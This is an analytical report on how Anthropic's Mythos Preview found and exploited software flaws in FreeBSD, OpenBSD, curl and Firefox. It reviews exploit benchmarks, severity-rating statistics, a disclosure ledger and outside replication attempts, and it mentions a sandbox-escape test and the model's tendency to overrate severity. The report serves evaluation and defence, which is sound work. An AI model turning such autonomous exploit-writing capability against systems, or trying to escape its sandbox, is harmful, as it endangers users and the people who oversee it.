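Newspapers paid more attention to individual flaws that had survived for decades. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that many services use to process video, was less serious. Anthropic judged that it was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The worst of the three, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, lets an attacker anywhere on the internet take complete control of certain servers.

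Anyone can examine these flaws now that they are public, so they are strong evidence that the model found something real. Their age is weaker evidence that they were hard to find, since a flaw can last 17 years either because it is subtle or because nobody looked at that file. Age is stronger evidence in the case of FFmpeg, which researchers have fuzzed heavily for years. According to flyingpenguin, the AI security start-up AISLE soon reported that much smaller models could also detect the FreeBSD flaw.

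The FreeBSD case is Anthropic's best public example of a complete attack. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit in several hours, with no human help after the first request. An outside research company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. The advance was therefore that Mythos Preview worked without guidance. Outsiders would need the trace to check this, because they can't tell from the finished exploit whether anyone helped.

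According to the post, all the exploits it discusses worked against systems with every defence switched on. The FreeBSD result is less impressive than it sounds because, as Anthropic openly explained, the defences that normally stop this kind of attack happened not to cover the faulty code. In other cases people did help, as when Anthropic's researchers worked with Mythos Preview to make its partial exploits for several browsers more severe.

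Anthropic said that the few exploits it could describe were the simplest ones, but nobody outside the company could confirm this in April. An experiment with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is more informative because Anthropic reported the number of attempts. Researchers gave the model 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of those, and Anthropic described the two it thought most impressive. Some of this success may come from memory, since in a few tests on known Linux flaws the model referred to attack instructions that other people had published. Anthropic doubts that memory explains the results because, it says, the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws.

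Anthropic also reported failures, which counts in its favour. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had not managed any attack from outside the machine, although it produced nearly a dozen that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Tom's Hardware reported the failure and left out the successes. The system card also records that the model failed in a simulated industrial network and could not find a new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox.

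### From 198 reports to thousands of flaws

Carlini and colleagues claimed to have found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Nobody had reviewed most of them by hand. The model had rated the severity of each one, and Anthropic had hired security professionals to check 198 of the reports. They gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic reasoned that if this held for the rest, it had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

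Most of the flaws that Anthropic described involve errors in how a program handles memory. In addition to the reviewers, an automatic tool called Address Sanitizer can confirm such errors when they occur. Opus 4.6 had earlier sent Mozilla 112 reports of this kind, and all of them were real. The tool can't show how serious an error is. It also can't detect a logic flaw, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, because the program makes no memory error.

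Anthropic gave no margin of error for the 89%. If the 198 reports were a random sample, about 176 exact matches would mean that the true rate of agreement was probably between 84% and 93%. The corresponding range for the 98% is 95% to 99%. If the model had rated 3,000 reports as serious, an agreement rate of 84% to 93% would make 2,520 to 2,790 of those ratings right, and either number justifies the word "thousands". A sample of 198 is therefore large enough, and the claim's real weakness is not the one Tom's Hardware criticized, that it relied on "just 198 manual reviews".

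The sample was not random, because Anthropic sorted all the reports and sent the most severe to human reviewers first. Those may well be the easiest to judge, since a flaw that gives an attacker control of a whole server is hard to dispute. In an invented example, 500 of the 3,000 reports are clear-cut and the model is right on 89% of them, while the other 2,500 are doubtful and it is right on half. The model is then right on 445 plus 1,250 reports, or 1,695. Someone who reviewed only clear-cut reports would predict 2,670, which is 89% of 3,000. Reviewing more clear-cut reports would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

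Choosing severe reports can also inflate the agreement. If the model and the reviewers each called 90% of the reports critical and the rest high, at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is what chance would produce and 1 when agreement is perfect. In this example, 89% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.4. Anthropic did not publish the mix of ratings, so outsiders can't calculate the real kappa. It also didn't say whether the reviewers saw the model's rating before choosing their own, which would have biased them towards agreeing with it.

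Anthropic made its prediction conditional on the results holding for the remaining reports, but they did not hold. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 reports that the model had rated high or critical, and Anthropic disclosed that they had confirmed that severity in only 62.4%. The April claim of thousands may still be correct, but the 198 reviews were a poor guide to how many of the model's ratings reviewers would confirm.

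*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), a government guide for outside testers, recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. The advice also applies to a model that rates its own findings, since that model is an automated scorer. Anthropic could have followed it with little extra effort by drawing 198 reports at random from the full set, or a fixed number at random from each severity level.

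### The May 2026 follow-up

Six weeks after the launch, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic published results from three newer tests of exploit-writing. They said that no public test had been hard enough for Mythos Preview in April.

ExploitBench came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The engine's internal sandbox, which is meant to contain attacks, stays on during the test. A program scores each attempt on 16 abilities, with no human or AI judge. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine for 21 of the 41 flaws. That total combines two versions of the test with three attempts each, so the model had up to six chances at each flaw. No other model took full control in the same harness, although one did so for two flaws using a private harness. Full control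 of the engine amounts to taking over a browser tab, and an attacker would need to do more to reach the rest of the computer.

ExploitGym, run with such defences off, is much larger, with 898 fixed flaws. Given two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the assigned flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Counting attacks through other flaws, Mythos Preview captured the hidden string in 226 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 36. The first count is better for measuring whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but the second is closer to the danger, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

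Mythos Preview outperformed Opus 4.6 by about ten to one on the assigned flaws in ExploitGym, about six to one by the looser count, and ninety to one in the earlier Firefox test. All three results show a large improvement, but its size depends so much on the test that a policy paper should not present any single ratio as the measure of progress.

The third test is SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped create. It uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The test covers 12 real thefts reported after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Given eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview stole a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model. Much of that gap arose because only Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts. With so few targets, one or two valuable ones can determine the dollar total.

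Anthropic still ran the Claude models in these tests. But for ExploitBench, outsiders chose the flaws and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic gave them the transcripts of its runs so they could verify the results. This arrangement is far stronger than the one in April. A vendor could still report results selectively, because outsiders can't see the runs it withholds.

### What a vendor should report

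A vendor's own test can show that its system completed a particular task under stated conditions, especially when success can be checked mechanically, as with copying a secret file. It can also show that a new model does better than the vendor's older ones on the same task. It can't show how the system would perform on targets the vendor didn't choose, or whether the system beats tools the vendor never tried.

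A reader needs six facts to judge even the narrower claims: the number of attempts, the failures, the total cost, any human help, the harness and a baseline for comparison. The description of the harness should include which of the target's defences were on. Anthropic supplied many of these facts in April, but not consistently.

| Fact | Firefox test | Search for new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 250 | 1,000 on OpenBSD and several hundred on FFmpeg, with no overall total |
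| Failures | 29 runs with partial control and 40 with no progress | Several described, with no overall rate of false reports |
| Cost | Not given for Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 for OpenBSD and about $10,000 for FFmpeg, with no overall total |
| Human help | None mentioned beyond the prompt and supplied crashes | None after the first prompt for almost all flaws found, but some for browser exploits |
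| Harness | Described, including the missing sandbox | Described |
| Baseline | Two earlier Claude models | No other model or tool given the same search |

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a fuller standard after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere. The standard has 28 criteria, and a reader can mark each as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological knowledge but expected it to be fairly easy to extend to hacking.

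Anthropic's Firefox test does well on one of STREAM's more demanding criteria, which requires developers to report what happens when they change the test conditions, partly because this makes it harder to publish only flattering results. Anthropic reported what happened when it removed the two bugs, and critics needed that result to make their best argument. But STREAM also counts only what appears in a single document, so to meet the standard, the technical post would have had to include that result beside the 181 successes, where journalists would have seen it.

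The sample of 198 would score badly on McCaslin and colleagues' criteria. For human grading, they want developers to report how many graders there were, how they were recruited, whether they worked blind, how many judged each item and how closely they agreed. A developer that uses only some of a test's items must also explain how it chose them. Anthropic disclosed little about its graders except that they were professional contractors.

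STREAM also requires a comparison with human performance, or an explanation of why there is none. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview took hours to produce exploits that experts said would have taken them weeks. The experts were estimating their own speed, and none was timed on the same tasks. Under STREAM, developers must also state which score would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they set that score before running the test. Anthropic set no such score for the Firefox test, so readers had to decide afterwards whether to judge the danger by the 72.4% or the 4.4% result.

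The standard needs two additions for hacking. It covers limits on computing time and text, but not the total cost, which determines who could afford the same attack. It also has no criterion for human help during a run, and the FreeBSD comparison depends entirely on that help. Because the standard covers only the quality of the reporting, a vendor could meet every criterion while describing a bad test.

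McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out details that would help attackers, as long as it shares those details with an independent body such as AISI and includes that body's statement in the report. In April, Anthropic could have given such a body the full list of reports and let it choose the 198.

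## Disclosed software flaws, checked by outsiders

On 22 May 2026, six weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a dashboard of the flaws its models had found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The dashboard included running totals and a list of individual findings. Security firms, software maintainers and one persistent critic have since examined parts of this record. They disagree widely about how many of the findings matter, largely because they looked at different findings and applied different rules.

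### How the fingerprints work

Every entry in the ledger starts as a hash commitment, the kind of fingerprint Anthropic had already used in April for documents it was withholding. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the procedure. Anthropic records each finding in a text file with a fixed format, listing the project, the exact version of its code, the location of the flaw, a description, steps for reproducing the problem and any severity ratings available by then. It runs the file through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a string of 128 characters, and publishes only the string. Changing one letter or space in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to recover the file from the string or to write a second file that produces the same string. When the secrecy period ends, Anthropic releases the file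 so that outsiders can repeat the calculation.

A match proves that the file existed by the time the string was published and hasn't changed since. The file contains Claude's original severity rating, for instance, so Anthropic can't lower that rating later to make the model look like a better judge of severity.

As with the April fingerprints, a match doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious. It also can't show that the model found the flaw alone, because the file would look the same if a researcher had steered the model or found the flaw without it. Showing that a secret exploit works takes a different method, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the evidence.

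A match also doesn't show that the vendor has included its failures. Anthropic commits only to findings that it has reported or plans to report, so a finding that reviewers reject may never appear. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, against 37,966 candidate findings, according to Anthropic (2026). The ledger can also omit successes. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) noted in June that it lacked the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April, though the flaw has since appeared on the dashboard. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and on which ones attackers are using, so that customers know what to fix first. VulnCheck benefits if buyers distrust severity ratings from other sources, but anyone can check Garrity's counts against the public ledger.

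A vendor could cheat by committing to several conflicting versions of a report and later opening whichever turned out to be right. Anthropic's rule that it never removes a fingerprint makes this visible, because the fingerprints of the other versions would stay in the ledger, either unopened or marked as withdrawn.

The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than they look, because an outsider can confirm only that a fingerprint existed by the day someone else saved a copy of it. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that a finding's commitment date "can be proved" from the ledger, but it now warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint. Anthropic also didn't update the ledger for about three months after opening it, so an entry dated June may have had no public fingerprint until the end of August. This gap matters if a vendor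 claims to have found a flaw first or to have had a capable model by a certain date. Vendors could close the gap by publishing each fingerprint on the day they make it.

### What counts as a true positive

The dashboard follows findings from the model's first suspicion to a released patch.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
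| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model has produced, before anyone checks it. The 37,966 is therefore a count of suspicions, of which the firms had examined only one in six. Anthropic also says that it has disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities, which can mislead. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) that Anthropic uses "disclosed" for reports sent to maintainers, not for flaws made public. Almost two thirds of the 5,087 went out with no outside review, some of them because maintainers had asked for them in that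 form. Anthropic warns that these unreviewed reports may contain false positives.

The other reports went through one of six security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes the report for the maintainer. If the firm calls the finding valid, Anthropic counts it as a true positive, even if someone had already reported the flaw or the maintainer probably won't fix it. A maintainer might leave a flaw alone, for example, because the faulty code can't normally be reached or because the project never promised protection against that kind of attack. Anthropic relies on the firm's verdict because it learns only later what the maintainer thinks. It describes the resulting figure as "one proxy for impact" and accepts that the firms may have approved some false findings and rejected some real ones.

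The 94.2% is fairly good evidence that few of the findings sent to the firms were false alarms. That partly answers Schneier and Lie, who complained in April that outsiders didn't know the false-alarm rate. But it isn't the share of findings that were new vulnerabilities worth fixing. It also can't be applied to the 31,590 candidates the firms haven't reviewed, because Anthropic gives priority to those of critical and high severity. And a true-positive rate ignores the flaws a model missed, so a model that reported one real flaw and overlooked fifty would score 100%.

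Anthropic engaged the six firms and presumably pays them, but its dashboard doesn't give the terms. A firm paid for each confirmed flaw would gain directly from approving a bad report, unlike one paid for each review. Either may want to keep a large customer, but sending maintainers a stream of bad reports would hurt its reputation. The firms' verdicts deserve more trust than the model's opinion of its own work, but less than those of reviewers chosen by someone other than Anthropic.

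### How serious the flaws were

The May review covered 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and it undercut the sample of 198 reports that Carlini and colleagues had relied on. The six firms assessed nearly all of the findings, and Anthropic assessed a few itself. The reviewers confirmed the severity of 1,094 findings (62.4%) and judged another 493 to be real but less serious than the model had rated them. The other 165 were false alarms, so 90.6% of the findings were real.

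Anthropic applied the 62.4% confirmation rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and projected that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed at that level. This assumes that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. Its vaguer claim in April, of thousands of serious flaws, would be true even if the rate for the unreviewed findings were much lower. Reviewers had already confirmed 1,094, so confirming another 906 of the remaining 4,450, or about 20%, would bring the total to 2,000.

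Agreement looks far better on the November dashboard, where Anthropic compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. The ratings match exactly in 88.0% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is high at about 0.78, calculated from the published figures. Claude rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms put 1,373 of them (96%) at the same level.

Much of this improvement probably comes from the choice of findings. The comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports the serious ones first, so a finding that a firm downgrades to medium is less likely to be included. Reviewers had downgraded 493 findings by May, but the November comparison contains only 57 that went from high or critical to medium or low. Unless the firms later raised hundreds of their ratings, most of the 493 are missing.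 Even among the included findings, the firms agreed with only 170 of the 302 that Claude had called critical.

Maintainers often rated flaws as less severe than Claude did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity didn't say how many findings this covered.

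| | May review | September audit | November comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings included | Those the model rated high or critical | Those with a maintainer's rating | Those in the ledger that a firm had reviewed |
| Number | 1,752 | Not given | 1,868 |
| Who judged | Mostly the six firms | Maintainers | The six firms |
| Model rated high or critical | 100% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| Judges rated high or critical | 62.4% | 51.3% | 75.5% |

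The 62.4% and 51.3% figures cover different groups of findings, so the gap between them does not show a decline. The May group includes false alarms, which lower its figure. The September group has few of them, because a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, and maintainers don't rate reports they reject. A proper comparison would need both the firm's and the maintainer's ratings for one fixed set of findings.

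The September figures imply that maintainers upheld between 47% and 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings. The share is 56% (51.3 out of every 91.5) if maintainers never gave a high rating to a flaw that Claude had rated lower, and 47% if they did so as often as the totals allow.

Some of the gap comes from different severity rules rather than mistakes. Anthropic notes that Claude doesn't have each project's rules when it rates a flaw, and that one maintainer may rate a flaw critical when another would rate it low. Garrity objected in June that the ledger gave ratings without the reasoning behind them. CVSS, a standard scoring system, breaks severity into parts, such as whether an attacker must already have an account on the machine. If Anthropic published the rating for each part, readers could see where Claude and a maintainer disagreed.

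### curl

curl is a tool for transferring data that its developers estimate is installed more than 20 billion times. It is also among the most heavily tested programs of its kind. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, described what happened when someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code for him. The resulting report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one, at low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it didn't claim were vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were wrong.

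Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more, or more advanced, flaws than earlier AI tools. But he noted that those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, which left fewer easy flaws for Mythos Preview to find. Five findings are also too few to establish a rate, since one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

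The Mythos scan also missed many vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that a later release fixed 18, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, which a community search had found after the scan. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's tool, Codex Security, showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the start-up AISLE found six more within days. AISLE competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had reason to advertise this.

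On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanning service reported a flaw that Stenberg called one of curl's worst in a long time. A malicious server could, in principle, run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. It rated the flaw high rather than critical because an attack would work only under many specific conditions. Anthropic's tools had found nothing three weeks earlier, in August, so that result had been poor evidence that the code was safe.

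The service, OSS Scanner, opened to other projects in October. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that human review had become the bottleneck. Projects that enrol get the model's reports without any human check, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026). On 5 November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Claude had rated one medium and the rest low.

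Stenberg (2026) gave the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five of the reports were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

Forty-one of the 45 reports (91%) therefore pointed to a real problem, close to the true-positive rates on Anthropic's dashboard. Only 11% described a vulnerability. Anyone quoting a true-positive rate needs to say whether it counts all real problems or only vulnerabilities. VulnCheck cited curl's early verdicts as a reason to doubt the dashboard's 94.2%. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the 94.2% covers only findings the firms had reviewed, and no firm had reviewed the curl findings.

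Maintainers have biases too, because every confirmed vulnerability means an advisory and more work. Stenberg describes curl's team as close to its limit and says the project now demands more before it calls something a vulnerability. He complains that many AI-written reports depend on combinations of options that no real user would choose. The 11% partly reflects this stricter policy. But since late October curl has assessed low- and medium-severity reports in public, so anyone can read the discussion and object to a verdict.

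### Firefox

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs found by Mythos Preview, of which Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. An organisation doesn't put that much work into imaginary flaws, so the fixes are strong evidence that the model found real ones. Mozilla also made 12 of the bug reports public months earlier than it normally would, though it says the selection was "somewhat arbitrary".

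Mozilla rates a bug high when something ordinary, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it and the result is a recognisable kind of memory error. It generally doesn't build exploits to check whether attackers could use these bugs, because it would rather use the time to find and fix more. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that anyone has shown an attack. One such bug usually isn't enough to take over the browser, and several of the published reports assume that the attacker already controls part of it, so the 180 high-rated bugs are not 180 ways to break into Firefox. The curl project considers more directly whether a flaw could hurt real users, so its ratings and Mozilla's don't measure the same thing.

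The methods also differed. After Anthropic sent an initial batch of bugs in February, Mozilla built its own harness and tuned it using Opus 4.6. It then ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file. The harness could write and run test cases, which filtered out suspected bugs that the model couldn't reproduce. In curl's scan in May, the model checked its findings by rereading the source code, which may be why the list included documented behaviour. Anthropic notes that Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla attributes the increase to both better models and much better techniques for using them.

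Neither project thought the flaws were of a new kind. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen none that "an elite human researcher" couldn't have found. Stenberg said that AI tools find new instances of familiar mistakes. But Mozilla could now find and fix more flaws in a month than before.

### Why so few patches

By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, or 12%. Critics have treated the low share as a bad sign since the spring. Schneier wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data" (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). VulnCheck called the November figures damning (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

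In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches: most reports were still inside the usual 90-day deadline, some maintainers had released fixes without announcing them, and many maintainers were overloaded. A few had even asked it to slow down. The deadline no longer explains much, because every report sent by 22 May had passed 90 days by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those 1,596 reports, most of the reports would still be unpatched, though some may since have turned out to be duplicates. Anthropic also said that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched bugs.

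It is easier to confirm that maintainers are overloaded. Mozilla could assign more than 100 people to the work, and businesses using Anthropic's commercial scanner on their own code fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Volunteers can't work at that pace, so a low patch count among their projects is weak evidence that the reports were bad. It doesn't show that the reports were good either, since maintainers also leave a flaw unpatched when they think it doesn't matter. The 3,635 "acknowledged" reports show only that a maintainer replied. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many reports maintainers had rejected, and why.

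Patch counts can also overstate the number of vulnerabilities. Within two weeks, the curl project had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in the November batch, but only five of the 41 were vulnerabilities. Anthropic is right that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact than the number of true positives, but patch counts include fixes for ordinary bugs.

VulnCheck preferred a lower number, the 217 findings that the ledger marks as fixed. That is very likely an undercount, because VulnCheck's own search traced 442 CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) to Anthropic. But the gap between 217 and the 629 patches Anthropic reports is a fair complaint. In September, the dashboard listed 421 patched findings and the ledger 202. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, which would explain a short lag. But all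 421 should have been past that wait by November, when the ledger still had only 217. Outsiders can trace about a third of the 629 patches through the ledger and must take Anthropic's word for the rest.

Anthropic marks a ledger entry as a duplicate when the finding turns out to be the same bug as another of its own. The ledger had more than 1,600 such entries in November, up from two in September, so more than a fifth of its entries were not separate flaws. The 37,966 candidates probably overlap too. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November, mainly because of duplicates. VulnCheck misread the marks as meaning that other people were finding the flaws first. Garrity's September audit is better evidence that others were finding the same flaws, because it identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

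A count of CVE records can miss nearly all of the bugs found. Mozilla, for example, grouped 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under just three records. VulnCheck found that attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it had traced to Anthropic, and took this as a reason to doubt the danger. But private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them, so one would expect a low number whether the flaws were harmless or the process had worked.

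## Repeating a vendor's result with other models and tools

A maintainer can confirm that a flaw is real, but to learn whether finding it took a model as powerful as the vendor says, other people have to try to get the same result. Soon after Anthropic's April announcement, several groups reported that they had matched some of Mythos Preview's showcase findings with public models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* described two of these attempts as "independent replication efforts". The attempts differed a great deal because people use "replication" for three different tests.

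The strictest test is to rerun the same system on the same target, which can expose a fluke or a false report. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could do this in April. A rerun can also become impossible later, because companies retire closed models and update them without explanation, whereas open-weight models, which anyone can download, remain available (*Revisiting Vul-RAG*, 2026). Even the same system rarely gives the same results twice. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and harness twice on the same code. On average, a single run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same combination found across both runs, so one failed rerun is only weak evidence against a vendor's result.

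A tester can instead try to get the same result from a different system, giving it only what the vendor's system had at the start. Success shows that the vendor's model isn't the only one with the ability. The easiest test is to show a model the flawed code and see whether it recognises the flaw. A model that passes might still not have found the flaw without being shown where to look.

### AISLE's first study

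AISLE, the Anthropic competitor that later found six flaws in curl, published its attempt within two days of the April announcement. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, ran the tests and published the full transcripts.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort started with the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw. Fort gave eight small or cheap models only the function that contained the flaw, told them that it handles login data from the network and that the sender controls the data's length, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight identified that the function copies the data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, which is tiny by current standards, and costs $0.11 per million tokens (words or parts of words).

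The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. Fort prompted the models to consider what happens when a counter wraps around, which is central to the flaw. Even with that hint, only one of eight models worked out the whole problem, and another got part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. Several small models passed while many larger ones failed. But Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and Anthropic's newer Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both pass it.

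Fort concluded that no model is best at everything and that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model". Fort's company sells a system and so benefits from that conclusion, but the FreeBSD result is easy to check, and others have since confirmed it.

### What the study left out

Fort had already done the search for the models, whereas a real attacker or defender would have to find the vulnerable function among millions of lines of code. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would manage alone, but argued that a well-designed harness narrows the search in the same way. A harness may be able to do that, but it would have to work without knowing where the flaw is, which this study didn't test.

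The models also raised many false alarms. After a reader, Chase Brower, said that one of them still flagged the repaired FreeBSD function as vulnerable, Fort ran six models three times each on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code, so they were only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when the code was vulnerable. Suppose that one function in a thousand has such a flaw, and that the models flag every safe function as often as they flagged the repaired one. A scan of a thousand functions would then produce one correct report and about 666 false ones. Most safe functions look less suspicious than the repaired one, so the real number of false reports would be lower, but we can't tell from Fort's test how much lower.

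No one built an exploit either. Fort told the models which defences were missing and asked how an attacker might proceed. Their reasoning was often good, but none thought of the method Mythos Preview had used to fit a large attack into a small space, and Fort didn't run the alternatives they proposed.

A model may be able to describe a flaw without being able to use it. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compared twelve set-ups on ten known flaws. In almost every run the model named the faulty function and the missing check. The set-ups differed in whether they could turn this into an input that triggered the flaw, and no model with fewer than 27 billion parameters did so on any of the tasks where results differed. Writing an exploit is harder than triggering a flaw. Anthropic reported that in the ExploitBench tests every model could trigger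 the flaws it was given, but none older than Opus 4.6 made any progress towards controlling the browser engine.

### Giving the model the whole file

Other groups made the search slightly more realistic by giving the model the whole file that contained the flaw. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran five models eight times each with a prompt that simply asked for the vulnerability. According to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), two of the 40 runs on the FreeBSD file named the right flaw as the main finding. When Semgrep supplied only the function containing the flaw, the three leading commercial models identified it in all 24 runs. Semgrep concluded that no model could find the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". That overstates its results, because the three models needed someone to pick out the right function but didn't need a description of the flaw.

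Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports better results from a more elaborate harness. Vidoc, which also sells AI security tools, had the model divide the file into pieces, then had a separate copy examine each piece with access to the rest of the code. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, but only came close on flaws in FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Vidoc didn't try to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and it didn't say how many false findings came from the other 41 pieces of the FreeBSD file.

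The two companies' results for Opus 4.6 show how much a harness can matter. The model missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three of Vidoc's. If both harnesses were equally good, the chance that the three successes would all be in Vidoc's runs would be only 1 in 165.

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) ran a more controlled test at University College London. They gave each of three models the right file for each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, and three attempts per flaw. Only six of the 54 attempts identified the right flaw, five by GPT-5.5 and one by a Claude model. The paper calls that Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists is dated May 2025, so the model tested was probably a much older version.

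The models usually reported something. They submitted 53 suspected flaws, most of which were plausible but weren't the one David and Gervais were looking for. Some of those may have been real flaws, since the scoring counted only matches with the published fix. David and Gervais don't claim to have refuted Anthropic, which described a much larger search.

### AISLE's scan of a whole kernel

In *System Over Model*, Fort replied to the objection about search by building and releasing a free scanner called nano-analyzer. It processes every file rather than guessing where flaws are likely. A cheap model first writes a briefing on the file, then looks for flaws, then sceptically reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the code.

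Fort first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, running each of six models three times on the original file and three times on the repaired one. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of the models had also been in the earlier test on the isolated function. Compared with that test, their false alarms fell from four in nine runs to one in nine, but their detections fell from nine in nine to six in nine. The count of false alarms excludes any about other parts of the file.

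The scanner then went through about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's internal review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 it ranked highest, with help from AI coding assistants, and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. Another, a memory error about 26 years old, was still under investigation when Fort published.

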